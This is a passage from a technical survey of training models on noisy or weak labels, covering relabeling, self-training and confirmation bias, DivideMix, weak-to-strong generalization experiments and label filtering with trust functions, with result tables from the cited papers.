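Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024), in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, compared the two options on labels with random errors, which some developers add to protect private information. They trained a network on the noisy labels and used it to predict a label for every training image. They then trained again, either on all the predictions or only on the images where the prediction matched the given label. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last three columns give test accuracy.

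| Dataset | Given labels that are right | Predictions that are right | Agreed labels that are right | First student | Relabel everything | Keep only agreed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.6 | 59.3 | 76.2 | 57.8 | 60.1 | 63.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.1 | 81.6 | 92.7 | 79.1 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.7 | 89.3 | 95.9 | 85.2 | 86.7 | 87.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.4 | 24.9 | 76.1 | 23.5 | 24.4 | 30.0 |
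| CIFAR-100 | 46.3 | 50.9 | 91.6 | 44.5 | 47.0 | 51.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.1 | 66.5 | 94.8 | 55.8 | 57.0 | 59.5 |

Dropping the images where the model and the label disagreed gave the better student in all six settings, although it left only 11% to 76% of the images. This method works well when errors are random. On a task with 100 classes, a random wrong label rarely matches the model's own mistake, so agreement is strong evidence that a label is right. Like confident learning, the method misses systematic errors that the model has learned.

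When 46.3% of the labels were correct, the first student fell just short of its labeler, and both retrained students surpassed the labeler. When 68.1% were correct, no student came close to the labeler. Retraining on the predictions in that setting still raised test accuracy by 1.2 points, even though the predictions were less accurate than the labels they replaced. The dispute condition determines how accurate the labels become, but a student's accuracy also depends on how the remaining errors are distributed.

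Das and colleagues also prove that relabeling everything can help. In their setting, a gap separates two classes, a labeler flips each label with probability *p*, and a simple linear classifier learns from these noisy labels. The classifier's mistakes are concentrated near the boundary, so it corrects many wrong labels further away. In a simulation with 300 items, 50 features and 40% of the labels flipped, retraining raised accuracy from 89% to 97.67%. With a narrower gap between the classes, accuracy was 68% before and after retraining.

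The proof requires a noise rate *p* near 50% and enough data for the first classifier to beat the labeler. The bound on that classifier's error falls exponentially with the number of items times (1 − 2*p*)². After retraining, this factor becomes roughly (1 − 2*p*). At a noise rate of 45%, the factor rises tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1. At 20%, it rises less than twofold, from 0.36 to 0.6, so retraining helps less when the labels are better.

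### Why the gains fade

In *self-distillation*, a student of the same design learns from the first model's probabilities, often mixed with the given labels, instead of its single best answers. *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (Das and Sanghavi, 2023) shows that this reduces the effect of noise but adds bias.

In a ridge regression with a true coefficient of 1 and a penalty strong enough to halve every estimate, the first model's estimate averages 0.5, and a student trained on its predictions with the same penalty averages 0.25. The squared bias rises from 0.25 to 0.56, while the variance due to label noise falls to a quarter. The total error falls from 1.25 to 0.81 if the first model's variance was 1, but rises from 0.50 to 0.63 if it was 0.25.

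The noisier the labels, the more weight the student should give to the first model's predictions. With enough noise, the best weight exceeds 1. At a weight of 1.2, for example, the student's target is 1.2 times the prediction minus 0.2 times the given label, so it trains partly against the labels. In classification experiments with 30% or 50% of the labels corrupted, Das and Sanghavi found that weights above 1 worked better on several datasets. Burns and colleagues use a related mixture of labels and predictions for language models.

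Repeated relabeling can correct more labels than a single round. According to *Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2024), each round reduces the influence of an item's own label relative to the average label of its class. A later student can therefore correctly classify a mislabeled item that its predecessor got wrong.

But further rounds eventually do harm. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) analyses linear models with more features than training examples. The first model learns from noisy labels, and each later one learns from its predecessor's predictions on new items. There are fewer examples than features, so each later model can recover only part of its predecessor's solution. Noise is spread over many directions and disappears quickly. Signal in directions along which the items vary a lot also disappears, but more slowly.

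Suppose there are twice as many features as examples, and the items vary 25 times as much along the signal as in any other direction. Each round then keeps 96% of the signal and roughly halves the variance due to noise. If the first model's error is 1.00, nearly all of it from noise, their formula gives an error of 0.075 after six rounds of self-training. By the twentieth round the error rises to 0.32, because the noise is gone and the signal keeps shrinking. With at least as many examples as features and no penalty, extra rounds change nothing because each student reproduces its predecessor exactly.

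### Confirmation bias

In *self-training*, a model repeatedly predicts labels, the developer selects some of them, and a model trains on the selected labels. The idea goes back at least to a 1965 paper by Scudder. Developers often use self-training to extend a small set of true labels to a large set of unlabeled items.

The main danger of relabeling is *confirmation bias*, in which a model trains on its own errors as labels. If a network labels a truck as a car with 60% confidence, training on that label may raise its confidence to 80%. The error is then more likely to pass the next round of selection and harder to correct.

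*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect on CIFAR-10. A network started with a few true labels and relabeled the remaining images after each pass through the data. Its certainty in its wrong predictions rose steeply during training. With 500 true labels, it finally misclassified 52.4% of the validation images. A network trained only on the 500 true labels, with somewhat stronger image alterations, misclassified 43.6% of the test images, so self-training probably increased the error rate.

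They then tried two remedies. *Mixup* blends pairs of images and their labels in the same proportions, for example 70% truck and 30% frog, which discourages overconfident predictions. The other remedy puts at least 16 images with true labels in every batch of 100, whereas random sampling would include only about one. The table shows the share of validation images misclassified.

| | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
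|---|---|---|
| Plain self-training | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

The remedies mattered most when true labels were scarce. Putting more true labels in each batch did not always help. With 500 true labels, the error rose to 19.4% when each batch contained 64 of them. The results also depended on the network's design. With a different design, both remedies together left an error of 29.5%, which fell to 10.9% after the researchers added stronger image alterations and randomly switched off parts of the network during training.

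*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) measures confirmation bias by the accuracy of a model's own labels at the end of training. It finds that bias is greater when there are fewer true labels, and that final models are better when the labels are better at the start.

Training too long between relabelings entrenches mistakes further. In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026), models labeled recordings for emotion and emphasis. When they trained for 50 passes through the data per round, their emotion labels became much worse than the initial model's. Ten passes per round gave the most reliable results.

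### Noisy Student

In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) used self-training to set a record on ImageNet. They made the student at least as large as its labeler and made its task harder by adding distortions during training. The "noise" in the title refers to these distortions, not to wrong labels.

Their first labeler, a network trained on ImageNet's own labels, was 85.0% accurate. It assigned class probabilities to photographs from a collection of about 300 million. The researchers discarded photographs that a small network had classified with 30% confidence or less, then balanced the classes, which left 81 million different images. They trained a student, about seven times as large as the labeler, on these and the original ImageNet images. During training, they distorted the student's images and randomly switched off parts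 of its network, but the labeler used clean images and its whole network.

The student reached 87.6% accuracy. When it became the labeler for a new student of the same size, the new student reached 88.1%, and a third round with more unlabeled images per batch reached 88.4%. The same large network trained only on ImageNet's labels reached 85.5%, so size accounted for 0.5 points of the total gain and self-training for the other 2.9.

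A student that copied its labeler's probabilities exactly would have nothing left to learn from the unlabeled images unless they were distorted. The student must then give a distorted photograph the same label that the labeler gave the clean one, which is a form of the consistency that the expansion theory described earlier requires. Xie and colleagues tested the effect of distortions with a smaller network as both labeler and student. With 130 million unlabeled images, the labeler's accuracy was 84.0%, and the student's was 85.1% with distortions and 84.3% without. In a similar test with 1.3 million images, the labeler reached 83.3%, and the student reached 83.9% with distortions but 83.2% without.

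Noisy Student kept ImageNet's labels in the training set, so it had a large supply of trusted labels throughout. It shows that a student can surpass a good labeler, but it doesn't show what happens when most of the original labels are wrong.

### DivideMix

A few months later, Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, applied self-training to such labels. Like co-teaching, their method uses two networks that select data for each other, but it relabels the suspect images instead of dropping them:

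1. Train both networks briefly on all the labels.
2. Compute one network's loss on every image, and fit two bell curves to the losses, one for low values and one for high values. The chance that an image belongs to the low curve is its *clean probability*.
3. Pass these probabilities to the other network, which usually keeps the labels with a clean probability of at least 50% and treats the remaining images as unlabeled.
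4. Blend each kept label with the network's own prediction, in proportion to the clean probability. For each unlabeled image, average the predictions of both networks.
5. Sharpen these new labels towards their most probable class, train on them with mixup, and return to step 2.

Suppose an image has the label "frog" and a clean probability of 0.6, while the network gives "truck" 90% and "frog" 5%. The blended label is 62% frog and 36% truck. If the clean probability were 0.4, the method would discard the label and replace it with one based on both networks' predictions.

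The bell curves adapt to the data, so the method does not need the noise rate in advance, although Li and colleagues used a small validation set to decide how heavily to weight the unlabeled images at each noise rate. The table gives average accuracy over the last ten passes. The second column accounts for their random replacements sometimes being correct. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Labels that are right | Plain training | DivideMix |
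|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82 | 82.7 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 28 | 26.1 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19 | 16.8 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 | 61.8 | 76.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 21 | 8.8 | 59.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11 | 3.5 | 31.0 |

DivideMix was far more accurate than its training labels in every case except CIFAR-100 with 80% of the labels correct. On Clothing1M, where about 62% of the labels are correct, it reached 74.8% accuracy, compared with 69.2% for plain training.

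The second network contributed less than the design might suggest. Using one network instead of two lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 at the highest noise rate from 31.0% to 27.2%, and about half of that loss came from no longer averaging two networks' predictions at test time. Blending labels with predictions mattered more when the errors were between similar classes, such as deer labeled as horses. Removing it there lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.1% to 86.3%.

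### What the remedies assume

Most remedies for confirmation bias rely on the errors being inconsistent, so they do little against a labeler who takes all sarcasm literally. Altering the training items helps if a small change can lead the model to classify a misread item correctly. Soft labels and confidence thresholds help if the model is less confident when it is wrong. A threshold may also be a poor filter for random errors. Das and colleagues got better results by keeping the predictions that matched the given labels than by keeping the most confident ones.

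Using two models helps if they make different mistakes, which is more likely if they differ in more than their starting weights. *Beyond the Golden Teacher* (2026) paired a language model with a network that learns from links between documents. Starting from three true labels per class, each model labeled data for the other. Between 80% and 99% of the top tenth of each model's labels were right, and the language model's accuracy improved over the rounds on all four datasets. Trusted labels can help without a second model that makes different mistakes, but they must include the kinds of items the model gets wrong. For example, five hundred correctly labeled reviews without any sarcasm would not stop a model from reading sarcasm literally.

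In *SemiSAM-O1* (2026), the labels stopped improving once the inconsistent errors were gone. The system outlines structures in medical images, and its developers scored its labels by their overlap with the true outlines. The overlap rose from 47.3% to 73.5% in one round and to 76.7% in the next, then stayed there. The developers attribute the plateau to systematic errors. Restarting the model from scratch in each round did not remove these errors, because the labels carried them over.

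### Language models over several rounds

Language models can write their own training questions as well as the answers. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six self-training methods for 15 rounds on a four-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose, levelled off and then declined in all six.

They examined one method, R-Zero, in detail. One model writes mathematics problems, and another answers each problem several times. That model's most common answer becomes the label. The method keeps problems on which about half of the answers agree, because these are neither too easy nor too hard, but their labels are also far from certain. The table shows results on 500 other problems, with eight attempts at each.

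| Round | Accuracy of a single attempt | Problems solved in at least one of eight attempts | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

The model increasingly repeated a few solutions, and many correct ones disappeared. Wang and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no true labels. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's data and measure how much harder the next round's data are for it to predict. They stop when this difference stays below a tenth of its initial value for two rounds in a row. Across the six methods, stopping this way raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, less than a percentage point below the accuracy of the best round chosen in hindsight.

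Self-training can also fail without any initial gain. In *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025), a small model that reads images and text generated seven answers per product and trained on the consensus, and its accuracy fell. The paper suggests that the seven answers were too similar for their agreement to be good evidence that they were correct.

Label accuracy can fall because the questions are getting harder, even when the model is not getting worse. In *AERO* (2026), the accuracy of majority-vote labels fell to 35.06% by the fifth round, which the paper attributes partly to the model writing harder problems. Another way of checking answers produced labels that were more accurate throughout, by up to 20 points, but their accuracy also fell. By contrast, *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that label accuracy on a set of unlabeled problems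 rose steadily over three rounds as the method moved from easy problems to harder ones.

Breaking a hard problem into parts can slow the decline in label accuracy. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) compares labels that a model assembles from answers to smaller problems with labels it produces by answering the whole problem directly. When the task was finding routes through a grid, 99.1% of the assembled labels were right in the first round and 93.8% in the twelfth, although the problems grew each round. All the direct answers were wrong. When the task was writing computer commands, the accuracy of assembled labels fell faster, from 90.6% to 80.6% in three rounds, and the accuracy of direct answers fell from 7.9% to 0.5%.

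Another approach is to use a judge other than the student to choose between the original label and the student's answer. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) trained large language models on answers written by smaller ones. For each question, a judge built from the same small model then compared the original answer with one written by the student. If the judge preferred the student's answer, that answer replaced the original. They then trained a new student on the revised set.

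This procedure improved the student from round to round on mathematics, coding and safe instruction-following, and it also worked when hurried human workers wrote and compared the answers. Training the student directly on the same comparisons with direct preference optimization, a common method, brought little or no gain. Because the judge was unreliable, that method had to keep the student close to its starting point, so the student could not unlearn the mistakes it had copied. Replacing the training answers allowed larger changes. The judge made mistakes here too, but the dispute condition requires only that the judge's replacements be right more often than the answers they replace.

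## What do experiments with weak language-model labelers show?

Most experiments on weak language-model labelers follow the design of Burns and colleagues, who split a dataset in half and trained a small language model on the true labels of one half. The small model then labeled the other half, and they trained a larger model, the student, on only those labels. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

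The experiments used three kinds of task. The first was answering yes-or-no questions from 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of tweets, with both answers about equally common. The second was writing the best next move in chess puzzles. The third, taken from ChatGPT's training data, was predicting which of two replies people had preferred, so the "true" labels for that task are the choices of human raters.

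| Task | PGR after plain training | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | above 0.2 even for very weak labelers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 for the smallest labelers, above 0.4 for some pairs close in size | PGR falls |
| ChatGPT preferences | about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | little change |

Students surpassed their labelers in nearly every pairing, but on chess this did not always mean that training on the labels had helped. Pretraining had included games by players rated 1800 or higher, so the larger models could already solve some puzzles. Some students of very weak labelers ended up less accurate than they had been before training on the labels.

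The chess results improved when the researchers put two models of intermediate size between the labeler and the student, with each model labeling new puzzles for the next. The same method helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on preferences. For preferences, PGR rose by 0.1 to 0.2 when the researchers first trained the student to write the replies in the dataset, without showing it which ones people preferred. They measured this gain against a ceiling that had the same initial training.

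Plain training can also fail completely. Somerstep and colleagues report that GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from the answers of weaker models.

### How students pick up the labeler's mistakes

Theories of early stopping predict that a student learns the true pattern first and the labeler's mistakes later. Burns and colleagues observed this order on the preference task. When the student was much larger than the labeler, its accuracy rose and then fell, well before it had seen every example once. No example had come up twice, so the student could not have been memorising individual labels and was instead learning which kinds of mistakes the labeler makes.

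On language tasks, using true labels to stop training at the best point would raise PGR by about 0.15 compared with training to the end. Stopping when agreement with the labeler peaks on held-out examples requires no true labels, but gives only about a third of that improvement.

In many cases, the students agreed with their labelers more often than the labelers were right, so the students must have repeated some of the labelers' mistakes. Larger students repeated fewer of these mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

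To test whether mistakes do more harm when they are easy to imitate, the researchers used the numbers that represent science questions inside a language model. They trained a simple labeler on the first few of these numbers and a simple student on all of them, so the student could reproduce the labeler exactly. The student was hardly more accurate than the labeler. When they replaced the labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the student was much more accurate than the labels.

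In another test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to each question stating the labeler's answer, so a student could match the labels perfectly by copying it. The average PGR across the language tasks was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original questions. They warn that human mistakes may be just as easy for future models to predict, because those models will have been trained on so much human writing. If so, experiments with small models as labelers make the problem look easier than it is.

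### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues' most effective remedy on language tasks was a *confidence loss*, which relabels the data gradually during training. For a yes-or-no question, the student trains towards

target = (1 − α) × labeler's probability of "yes" + α × student's own verdict

The verdict is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

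Suppose the labeler gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, but the student's answer is "yes". At the start the target is 0.2, so training pushes the student towards "no". The target rises to 0.5 when α, the weight on the student's answer, reaches 0.375, and to 0.8 when α reaches 0.75. At a weight of 0.75, the target favors the student's answer however sure the labeler is. The labeler therefore has most influence early, before the student has learned many of the labeler's mistakes, and later training mainly reinforces the student's own answers.

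The confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest labeler and the largest student. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training. Confirmation bias could explain the difference, since reinforcing a student's answers helps only if those answers are already good. When the question contained the labeler's answer, the average PGR was only 0.046, even with the confidence loss.

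The method also uses outside knowledge. In each batch, it labels as "yes" the half of the examples with the highest probabilities of "yes", which is reasonable only because the researchers had balanced the two answers. This step made little difference for most pairs of models and datasets, but a considerable difference for a few.

Burns and colleagues checked their methods against true labels many times while developing them, which could have inflated the results. However, they kept the full GPT-4 model and about half of the language datasets out of that process.

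### Filters that use no true labels

Burns and colleagues also tried filtering the labels, keeping only the 5% to 20% in each class about which the labeler was most confident. This helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but not when 70% to 80% were. They found no gain on the datasets they tested from rewarding consistent answers to rephrased questions, which the expansion theory supports, or from using a loss function designed for noisy labels. Later researchers automated the search for better methods.

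EleutherAI tested filtering more thoroughly, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the labeler and Llama 3 8B as the student. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Plain training gave a positive PGR on all 21 informative datasets.

The filters relied on *probes*, simple classifiers that take as input the numbers inside a model as it processes a text. EleutherAI fitted each probe to the labeler's labels, using the middle layer of the student before fine-tuning. One probe took a vote among the 50 most similar examples, and another was a logistic regression. The researchers then dropped the labels that differed most from the probe's predictions, usually 10% of the data, and trained the student on the rest. They also tried a published filter called TopoFilter. Each of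 these methods did worse than training without filtering on many datasets and better on only a few.

Relabeling did not help either. Training the student on a probe's predictions instead of the labeler's labels again gave poor results on many datasets. In another experiment, the trained student relabeled its training data, and a fresh copy learned from the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. The confidence loss gave a higher score than plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). EleutherAI estimated that Burns and colleagues' results also show little effect for models of these sizes.

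EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. Another possible reason is that the probes learned from the labels they were supposed to check, so they would miss the labeler's systematic errors, like confident learning. Most of EleutherAI's runs also used the confidence loss by default, which may have left less for a filter to correct.

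### When the student keeps its own answers

True labels from another dataset can help decide which labels to trust. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a student model, Qwen-14B, to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. They had it answer school science questions from the ARC dataset, compared its answers with the true ones, and trained it to distinguish the questions it got right from those it got wrong.

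On a new dataset, the method kept the student's answer when the student assigned it a probability above 80%. Otherwise, it used the labeler's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The table compares this method with plain training and the confidence loss. SciQ has science questions, BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and CosmosQA has questions that require common sense. All figures are percentages.

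| Labeler and dataset | Labeler | Plain training | Confidence loss | Selective training | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 89.9 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 89.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 89.9 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 83.9 | 89.7 |

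Selective training gave the best student in every row, but that student's PGR ranged from 0.15 to 0.71. With GPT-2 as the labeler, the student stayed at least 10 points below the ceiling.

Choosing between labels explains only part of the improvement from selective training; the extra training with true ARC labels also helped. With Qwen-1.8B as the labeler, selective training beat plain training by about 2.5 points on each dataset. When the researchers trained a student on the ARC prediction task without using its predictions to choose labels, it still gained 1.9 points on SciQ, 1.7 on BoolQ and 0.9 on CosmosQA.

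The student's self-assessment also transferred less well to unfamiliar tasks. After training on ARC, it separated questions the student could answer from those it could not with an AUC of 0.89 on SciQ and 0.79 on BoolQ. On grade-school mathematics the AUC was 0.48, no better than guessing.

### Scoring labels with a trust function

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) also used true labels from related data, but assessed the labeler's answers instead of the student's. A *trust function* is any rule that scores each label from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be right. The paper's trust function is a small neural network that takes as input the labeler's hidden state, the numbers in the labeler's last layer as it finishes its answer.

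The method has four steps:

1. The labeler answers questions from a source dataset that has true labels. The researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
2. The small network learns to predict these marks from the hidden states.
3. The labeler answers the target questions, and the network scores each answer.
4. The student trains only on the answers with the highest scores.

On chess, the network ranked right moves above wrong ones with an AUC of 0.96. When it was given the hidden state at the end of the question, before the labeler had written a move, the AUC was 0.74. Much of the information therefore comes from the answer, but the question alone partly predicts whether the labeler will get it right.

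The table shows some of the results, as percentages. For the knowledge questions, the source dataset was MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, and the figures are averages over five other datasets. AIME and MATH are collections of mathematics problems. The source and target chess puzzles both came from Lichess. In each row, the unfiltered, filtered and true-label students trained on the same number of examples.

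| Task and student | Labeler | Untrained student | Unfiltered labels | Filtered labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, Qwen3-1.7B | 52.6 | 69.1 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| AIME, Qwen3-4B | 4.3 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 45.8 | 43.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
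| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

On knowledge questions, Qwen3-14B scored 27 points higher than its labeler before training, which alone would give it a PGR (performance gap recovered) of 0.78. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure, whose baseline is the untrained student's score instead of the labeler's. By this measure, training on the labeler's unfiltered labels gave the student 87% of the gain that true labels would have given, and training on filtered labels gave 101%.

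About half of the unfiltered labels were wrong, yet training on them raised this student's accuracy by 6.6 points. Filtering them added only 1.1 more. The student seems to have needed the labels mainly to learn what kind of answer the task requires. OLMo2-13B depended much more on the filter, gaining 0.9 points from unfiltered labels and 7.1 from filtered ones.

The MATH result is the clearest case for filtering, because training on the unfiltered labels made Llama-3.1-8B worse. The filter kept the 500 highest-scoring answers out of about 7,500. The researchers included this model because Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with spurious training signals, such as random rewards.

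In the chess experiments, the untrained score of 0% is a poor measure of how well the students could play, because untrained models often failed to write a move in a valid form. The labeler had the same problem, so the researchers first trained it on 10,000 puzzles with true labels. About 93% of the Qwen labeler's moves were still wrong, but the 14-billion-parameter student solved 38.1% of the test puzzles after training on a random sample of those moves. The labels probably taught the student to write moves in the expected form, so that it could use what it had learned about chess in pretraining. With so many errors, they can hardly have taught it to find good moves.

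A simpler filter, based on the labeler's own confidence, did nearly as well as the trust function in some cases. When the labeler first received five worked examples, this filter raised accuracy on knowledge questions by an average of 1.5 points over unfiltered labels across eight students, compared with 2.4 points for the trust function. Without the examples, the confidence filter raised accuracy by an average of only 0.1 points.

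### Had the trust function seen the answers?

The trust function may have had an unintended advantage on three of the five knowledge sets (OpenBookQA and the easy and hard parts of ARC), because it was probably trained on some of the questions it later scored, along with their true answers. MMLU's training questions come from older collections. The dataset description in GitCode's *cais mmlu* names ARC and OpenBookQA among them, and Hugging Face's *mmmlu* contains files for OpenBookQA and both parts of ARC. TensorFlow's *hendrycks test* lists 99,842 training questions, which matches the roughly 100,000 that Uzunoğlu and colleagues report using. *Trust Functions* does not discuss the overlap between training and test questions.

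The scores fit that explanation. For the Qwen labeler, the AUC was between 0.997 and 1.000 on the three overlapping sets, but 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations. A trust function trained on MMLU also did better on average than those trained on each target set (0.92 against 0.82), although unfamiliar data usually make a task harder. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute this to MMLU's larger size, which may also have contributed.

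Even so, filtering also helped on SciQ and SocialIQA, the two sets without a known overlap. Students trained on filtered labels were more accurate than those trained on unfiltered labels in all 16 comparisons, by an average of 1.3 points, compared with 3.2 points on the other three sets. On SciQ and SocialIQA, they were on average only 0.1 points less accurate than students trained on true labels. The overlap may have exaggerated the advantage of filtering, but it does not explain why filtered labels nearly matched true ones.

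### Cleaner labels or better examples?

A student can surpass one trained on true labels only if something other than label accuracy differs between them. Uzunoğlu and colleagues looked for this difference in chess puzzles, each of which has a difficulty rating. Their trust function preferred easier puzzles, so they drew an unfiltered sample with the same mix of difficulty. Training on this sample gave better results than training on an ordinary random one for students with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but slightly worse results for those with 8 and 14 billion. Easier puzzles therefore do not explain the larger students' gains.

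Next, they kept the selected puzzles but replaced the labeler's moves with the true ones, which changed only 4.7% of the labels. The table compares the students' accuracy in percent.

| Student | Random puzzles, labeler's moves | Random puzzles, true moves | Selected puzzles, true moves | Selected puzzles, labeler's moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1 | 23.0 | 24.8 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 36.3 | 35.3 | 35.4 |
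| Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 37.0 | 36.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 39.9 | 43.6 | 44.1 |

For the largest student, true moves on random puzzles added 1.8 points, and selecting the puzzles added another 3.7. Uzunoğlu and colleagues conclude that selection is the main source of the gains. That holds for the smallest and largest students in the table, but for the two in between, selected puzzles with true moves gave slightly worse results than random ones, and most of the improvement came from cleaner labels.

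The researchers measured how each example would change the student and found that the changes were more alike for selected puzzles than for random ones. This similarity may make the selected puzzles easier to learn from.

In every row, the labeler's moves worked slightly better than the recorded answers, perhaps partly because some recorded answers were not the best moves. When the two differed, Stockfish often rated the labeler's move higher.

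Training that favors easy examples may not improve a model on hard ones, even when its average accuracy is good. Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy chess puzzles, with true labels. The models did well on the test set as a whole, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training.

### A chain of students

If a filtered student surpasses its labeler, it can label data for the next student. Uzunoğlu and colleagues built such a chain for chess, starting with the 0.6-billion-parameter labeler and ending with Qwen3-14B. They compared it with training each student directly on the first labeler's moves.

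| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, direct | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Unfiltered, chain | 30.1% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Filtered, direct | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Filtered, chain | 36.9% | 40.1% | 48.2% |
| True labels | 36.2% | 37.0% | 40.0% |

The chain added 4.1 points for the largest student with a filter, but only 1.0 without one. Part of that gain came from having a better labeler at the end. Setting aside the comparison with a model not trained on chess labels, Qwen3-14B reaches 46.1% when Qwen3-8B labels for it directly and a filter is used.

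The chain still needs true labels at every step. Each new labeler has different hidden states, so it needs its own trust function, trained on puzzles with known answers.

### What filtering with true labels costs

Trust functions can work with fewer true labels than the best results required. On chess, the AUC was 0.76 with 100 labeled puzzles, 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. But the labels must come from a similar task. A trust function trained on chess and applied to knowledge questions had an AUC of 0.56, barely better than guessing.

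Anyone who has that many true labels could also train the student on them directly. In the chess experiments, the true-label students trained on 50,000 puzzles. Qwen3-14B did better with filtered labels (44.1%) than with true labels (39.9%), but OLMo2-13B did much worse with filtered labels (41.5%) than with true labels (54.5%). True labels are therefore sometimes more useful for choosing examples and sometimes more useful for training the student directly, so a developer would have to try both.

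The developer also has to decide how many labels to keep. On knowledge questions, the researchers set this number with the help of true labels from the target set, by counting how many of the labeler's answers were right, up to a limit of 2,000. They also describe a procedure for developers who cannot do this. It requires a small sample of target items with true labels and uses the bound

true noise rate ≤ observed noise rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

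where *n* is the number of sampled items above a given score and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. On chess, with δ at 10%, about 474 of 3,000 sampled puzzles scored above the chosen threshold. The square root is then 0.049, so to guarantee at most 10% wrong labels, no more than about 5% of those 474 may be wrong.

This threshold kept 16.1% of the remaining puzzles, and fewer than 10% of the kept labels were wrong. However, the guarantee strictly holds only for a threshold fixed in advance, and after a correction for trying 3,000 thresholds, none met the target.

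### Why the results differ

EleutherAI found no benefit from filtering, while Uzunoğlu and colleagues found a consistent one. Their experiments differ in several ways, so the cause is uncertain, but what the filter learned from probably matters. EleutherAI's probes learned only from the labeler's labels, whereas the trust function used true labels to learn where this type of labeler goes wrong, so it could recognise the labeler's consistent mistakes. In selective training, the student also used true labels to learn when its own answers were reliable.

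The filters also differed in how much they discarded. If 25% of the labels are wrong, dropping 10% of the data leaves at least a sixth of the remaining labels wrong. The trust function could be far more selective. The labeler was right on 6.9% of the chess puzzles, so selecting 50,000 puzzles with 95% of the labels right required a pool of at least 690,000.

Such selective filtering would normally leave a student with fewer labels than an unfiltered student, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed this disadvantage by giving the unfiltered student a random sample the same size as the filtered set. This isolates the quality of the selection. However, a developer without a filter would use the whole pool, and more labels can make up for noise. EleutherAI compared its filtered students with students trained on all the data, so the benefit of filtering had to make up for the loss of the discarded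 data.

Label quality may also matter. Burns and colleagues' filter stopped helping once 70% to 80% of the labels were right, and most labelers in *Trust Functions* were well below that accuracy. When a student already did well with unfiltered labels, as Qwen3-14B did on knowledge questions, even a trust function with access to true labels could add only about a point.

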